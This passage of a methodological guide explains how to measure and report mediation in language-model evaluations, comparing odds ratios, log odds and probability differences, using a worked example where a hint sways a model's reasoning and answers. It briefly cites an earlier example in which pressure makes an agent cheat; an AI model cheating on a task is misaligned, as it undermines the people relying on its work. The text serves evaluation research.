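Another argument for log odds comes from how language models choose words. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. If B and C are the only options, the log odds of B are B's score minus C's. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace a model's internal states, argues that such differences are a natural unit because one component of the network can easily add a fixed amount to them. Adding 1 to the log odds raises the probability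 of B from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%.

This argument applies to one answer after one text. The odds ratios in a mediation analysis come from probabilities averaged over many texts and questions, so they no longer correspond to sums of scores inside the model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating a version of the log-odds ratio for each pair of sentences and then averaging the results.

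Log odds also emphasise changes near 0% and 100%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) counts this as an advantage, since a rise from 99% to 99.9999% is less than one percentage point but has an odds ratio of about 10,000. Such a rise matters a great deal if the outcome is safe behaviour, because failures fall from one in a hundred runs to one in a million, but it hardly matters if the outcome is a hinted answer to a quiz question.

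The main practical objection to odds ratios is that people read them as risk ratios. Someone who sees an odds ratio of 6.46 may well think the hint makes B more than six times as likely, when the true figure is under four.

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a named subject. The last token of the name had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times their effect when measured by logit difference.

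Most evaluations are clearest if they report the four probabilities and their differences before the odds ratios. *Beyond Patching* (2026) similarly argues for reporting probability differences alongside logit differences, because probability differences always lie between −1 and 1 and are easier to compare across prompts.

### Odds ratios do not average across questions

Suppose a hint raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.5 on half the questions and from 0.5 to 0.9 on the other half.

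| Questions | Without the hint | With the hint | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 40 points |
| Second half | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 40 points |
| All | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.44 | 2.33 | 40 points |

The hint multiplies the odds of B by 9 on every question but by only 5.44 overall. This is non-collapsibility again, now across questions instead of kinds of reasoning. A rise of 40 points multiplies the odds by less in the middle of the scale, from 0.3 to 0.7, than near either end. There is no confounding, because both prompts use the same questions, and a larger sample would not change the result.

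The overall difference is the simple average of the differences in the two halves. The overall risk ratio is a weighted average of the two halves' risk ratios, with each half weighted by how often the model answers B without the hint. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, show that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

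The same thing happens in medicine. The US drug regulator's guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (FDA, 2023) describes a hypothetical drug with an odds ratio of 8.0 both in patients with a certain biomarker and in patients without it, but 4.8 in all patients together. The FDA asks companies to state in advance which of these two kinds of effect they mean to estimate.

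According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), non-collapsibility can move an odds ratio toward 1 but never past it, and the shift is large only if the odds ratio within groups is far from 1 and the groups differ greatly in their starting risk. Both conditions are common in hint experiments, where a model may almost never give the hinted answer on one question and give it half the time on another.

This makes it risky to compare test sets by their pooled odds ratios. Suppose again that a hint multiplies the odds of B by 9 on every question. On one test set, the probability of B rises from 25% to 75% on every question, and the pooled odds ratio is 9. On another, it rises from 1% to 8.3% on half the questions and from 90% to 98.8% on the other half, and the pooled odds ratio is 1.38. The difference in probability also falls, from 50 points to 8, but that drop correctly reflects that the hint changes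 fewer answers on the second set.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. If a newer model answers more consistently, it will give a particular answer close to 0% or 100% of the time on more questions. Its pooled odds ratio will tend to be smaller, even if the hint shifts the log odds on each question as much as it did for the older model. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that hints affect the newer model less on individual questions.

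Two kinds of odds ratio are legitimate, and a report has to say which it contains:

- **The odds ratio for a typical question** comes from a regression that gives each question its own baseline, drawn from a common distribution. NIST, the US standards agency, compares models of this type with simple averages for estimating accuracy on benchmarks.
- **The pooled odds ratio** comes from averaging the probabilities over a fixed set of questions. It describes that set only, so models should be compared on the same questions.

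Adding covariates to a regression can move the estimate from one kind of odds ratio towards the other. *Making apples from oranges* notes that even in a perfect randomised trial, the odds ratio changes when the analyst includes a covariate that predicts the outcome. Two studies that adjust for different covariates can therefore report different odds ratios for the same effect. The averaging step in the earlier R code avoids this, and the FDA guidance describes the same procedure for total effects.

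### Several answers to "what share?"

Readers often want a single figure for how much of the hint's effect ran through the reasoning. Statisticians call this the *proportion mediated*, and there are at least three ways to calculate it. For the professor example, with the prompt changing first:

- **Log odds.** Cheng and colleagues divide the logarithm of the indirect odds ratio by the logarithm of the total. This gives 0.915/1.866, or 49%.
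- **Excess odds.** For rare outcomes, VanderWeele gives the formula DE(IE − 1)/(DE × IE − 1), where DE and IE are the direct and indirect odds ratios. This gives 2.59 × 1.50/5.46, or 71%.
- **Difference in probability.** The indirect effect is 21 of the 35.5 points, or 59%.

Changing the reasoning first gives another three figures.

| Scale | Prompt changes first | Reasoning changes first |
|---|---|---|
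| Log odds | 49% | 71% |
| Excess odds | 71% | 51% |
| Difference in probability | 59% | 63% |

The excess-odds formula works only when the prompt changes first. When the reasoning changes first, the share is (IE − 1)/(DE × IE − 1). Putting the second split's effects into the original formula gives 87%, which is not the share for either order.

These percentages would differ even with more data, and none of them is the only correct answer. If all 2,000 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the log-odds share would be 42% to 56% in one order and 63% to 79% in the other.

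When the outcome is rare, the excess-odds formula gives nearly the same share as the difference in probability. In the earlier example where pressure makes an agent cheat, both shares are 93% when the prompt changes first. The log-odds share is only 81%, even though cheating is rare, because logarithms measure multiples. The direct effect adds just 0.06 percentage points, but this raises the starting rate by almost half.

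The scales agree better when the effects are modest. *Chronic Post-Surgical Pain at 3 Months After Breast Cancer Surgery* estimates how much of ketamine's benefit comes from reducing severe pain soon after surgery. The total odds ratio was 0.60. The share was 53.7% when calculated from odds ratios and 49.8% from risk differences, even though the outcome was common, affecting 39% of patients. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The role of comorbidities*, used VanderWeele's formula to study air pollution and Alzheimer's disease. They found that high blood pressure, stroke and depression each accounted for less than 5% of the association. The effects were so small that the log formula would have given almost the same shares, but hints often have much larger effects.

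Shares calculated directly from regression coefficients are less reliable. *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis* (Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues, 2019) examined whether body fat affects the elasticity of an artery through heart rate in 360 people. With heart rate coded as high or low, three common formulas gave shares of 25%, 32% and 6%, while the causal method gave 7%.

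If a report has room for only one scale, the difference in probability is the easiest to interpret. The hint adds 355 B answers per 1,000 runs. Replacing the hinted reasoning with unhinted reasoning would remove 210 of them, or 59%. Deleting the hint before the model answers would remove 130, or 37%, which is less than the remaining 41%.

Sometimes it is better not to report a share. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that over a third of them reported one, including 21 studies with fewer than 500 participants, too few for a stable estimate. According to the review, a share can also look impressive when the effect is trivial. For example, if a hint raises the rate of B answers by one percentage point and 90% of that increase runs through the reasoning, the 90% is of little interest.

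### When the two paths oppose each other

A share makes sense only if both paths push the answer the same way. Suppose a hint would raise B answers from 20% to 50% if the reasoning stayed the same, but it also adds doubts about the professor's judgement to the reasoning, which bring the figure down to 35%. The direct effect is +30 points, the indirect effect −15 and the total +15, so the direct share is 200% and the indirect share −100%. If the reasoning brought the figure back to 20%, the total would be zero and the share undefined, even though each path would shift the figure by 30 points. This may happen in real models, since Zaman and Srivastava found negative indirect effects in Qwen-3-32B.

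Mahale works through a similar case in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, using the simulated chain in which a tool call usually copies a retrieval. The outcome is now 0.2 times the retrieval minus 0.8 times the tool call. Both were 1 in the original run, so the outcome was −0.6. Mahale then redraws the retrieval, which becomes 0 half the time:

1. If the tool call follows the new retrieval, the average outcome rises to −0.3. The total effect is +0.30.
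2. If the tool call stays at 1, the average outcome falls to −0.7. The direct effect is −0.10.
3. The mediated effect is the remainder, 0.30 − (−0.10) = +0.40.

The ratio of the mediated effect to the total is 0.40/0.30, or 4/3. A step that acted only through later steps would have a ratio of 1, so ranking steps by this ratio would put the retrieval above it. Mahale suggests this could easily happen in a real agent, for example if a retrieved document supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag.

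Mahale's ratio ignores signs, so it can also hide a conflict completely. In the sceptical-reasoning example, an indirect effect of −15 and a total effect of +15 would give a ratio of 1, as if the whole effect had run through the reasoning.

Mahale therefore proposes to calculate a share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. Otherwise the share is undefined, and the evaluator reports how often this occurred. Reducing 4/3 to 1 would wrongly class the retrieval as a pure mediator. The share is also undefined if the total effect is below a minimum set in advance, but Mahale does not count these cases as conflicts between paths. In tests on synthetic data, the rule excluded 80 of 240 steps, all because they had no effect. A rank correlation based on the shares rose from 0.70 to 0.86. Because exclusions can change a result this much, readers need to know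 how many there were.

The R package *manymome* similarly calculates a share only if all the effects have the same sign. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* describes an alternative, which it attributes to MacKinnon, of using absolute percentages. If this means dividing the size of the indirect effect by the combined size of both effects, Mahale's case gives 0.40/0.50, or 80%. The result always lies between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't show that the effects have opposite signs. Leaving the share undefined is better, provided the report still gives both effects with their signs.

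Evaluators should apply the rule to a whole test set or type of hint, not to single questions. With ten runs per question, chance alone will often give the two effects opposite signs, so the number of undefined shares would mostly reflect noise.

### What to report

In *A New Tool for Reporting Mediation Analyses*, VanderWeele, Cashin and colleagues (2022) present AGReMA, a 25-item checklist with a nine-item short form, as an optional aid. The short form leaves out sensitivity analysis, but evaluators of language models should still include that analysis because hidden causes can be strong in their data. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* found that most studies did not report the estimated effect of the mediator on the outcome. When the variables are yes-or-no, evaluators can calculate this effect from a table of counts.

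The following list adapts these ideas to language models and fills them in for the professor example. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Professor example |
|---|---|
| Coding | X: the professor's hint is in the prompt. M: the reasoning argues for B. Y: the answer is B. |
| B answers in each of the four groups | No hint: 80 of 100 runs that argue for B, 45 of 900 that do not. Hint: 360 of 400 and 120 of 600. |
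| Probabilities in the four cells | 12.5% and 48% in ordinary runs. 27% for the hinted prompt with unhinted reasoning, and 35% for the reverse. |
| Total odds ratio | 6.46 (5.16 to 8.09) |
| Split with the prompt changing first | Direct 2.59 (2.10 to 3.20), indirect 2.50 (2.19 to 2.85) |
| Split with the reasoning changing first | Direct 1.71 (1.45 to 2.03), indirect 3.77 (3.11 to 4.57) |
| Scale | Odds ratios pooled over all runs, without covariates. In percentage points, 14.5 + 21 or 13 + 22.5, for a total of 35.5. |
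| Share through the reasoning | 59% or 63% of the difference in probability, depending on the order. No undefined shares. |
| Questions and runs per question | Not specified. The intervals assume independent runs. |
| Judge accuracy | Not available, because the example assumes correct labels. |
| Selection rule | All 2,000 runs kept |
| Sensitivity to hidden causes | With both ratios at most 2, the pure direct effect lies between 1.78 and 3.94 and the total indirect effect between 1.64 and 3.64. This does not cover causes that the hint itself affects. |

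A reviewer can recalculate the cell probabilities, both splits and every version of the share from the counts alone. The reviewer cannot work out from the counts how accurate the judge was, how many questions the runs came from, or which runs the evaluator discarded, and so should ask for these first if they are missing.
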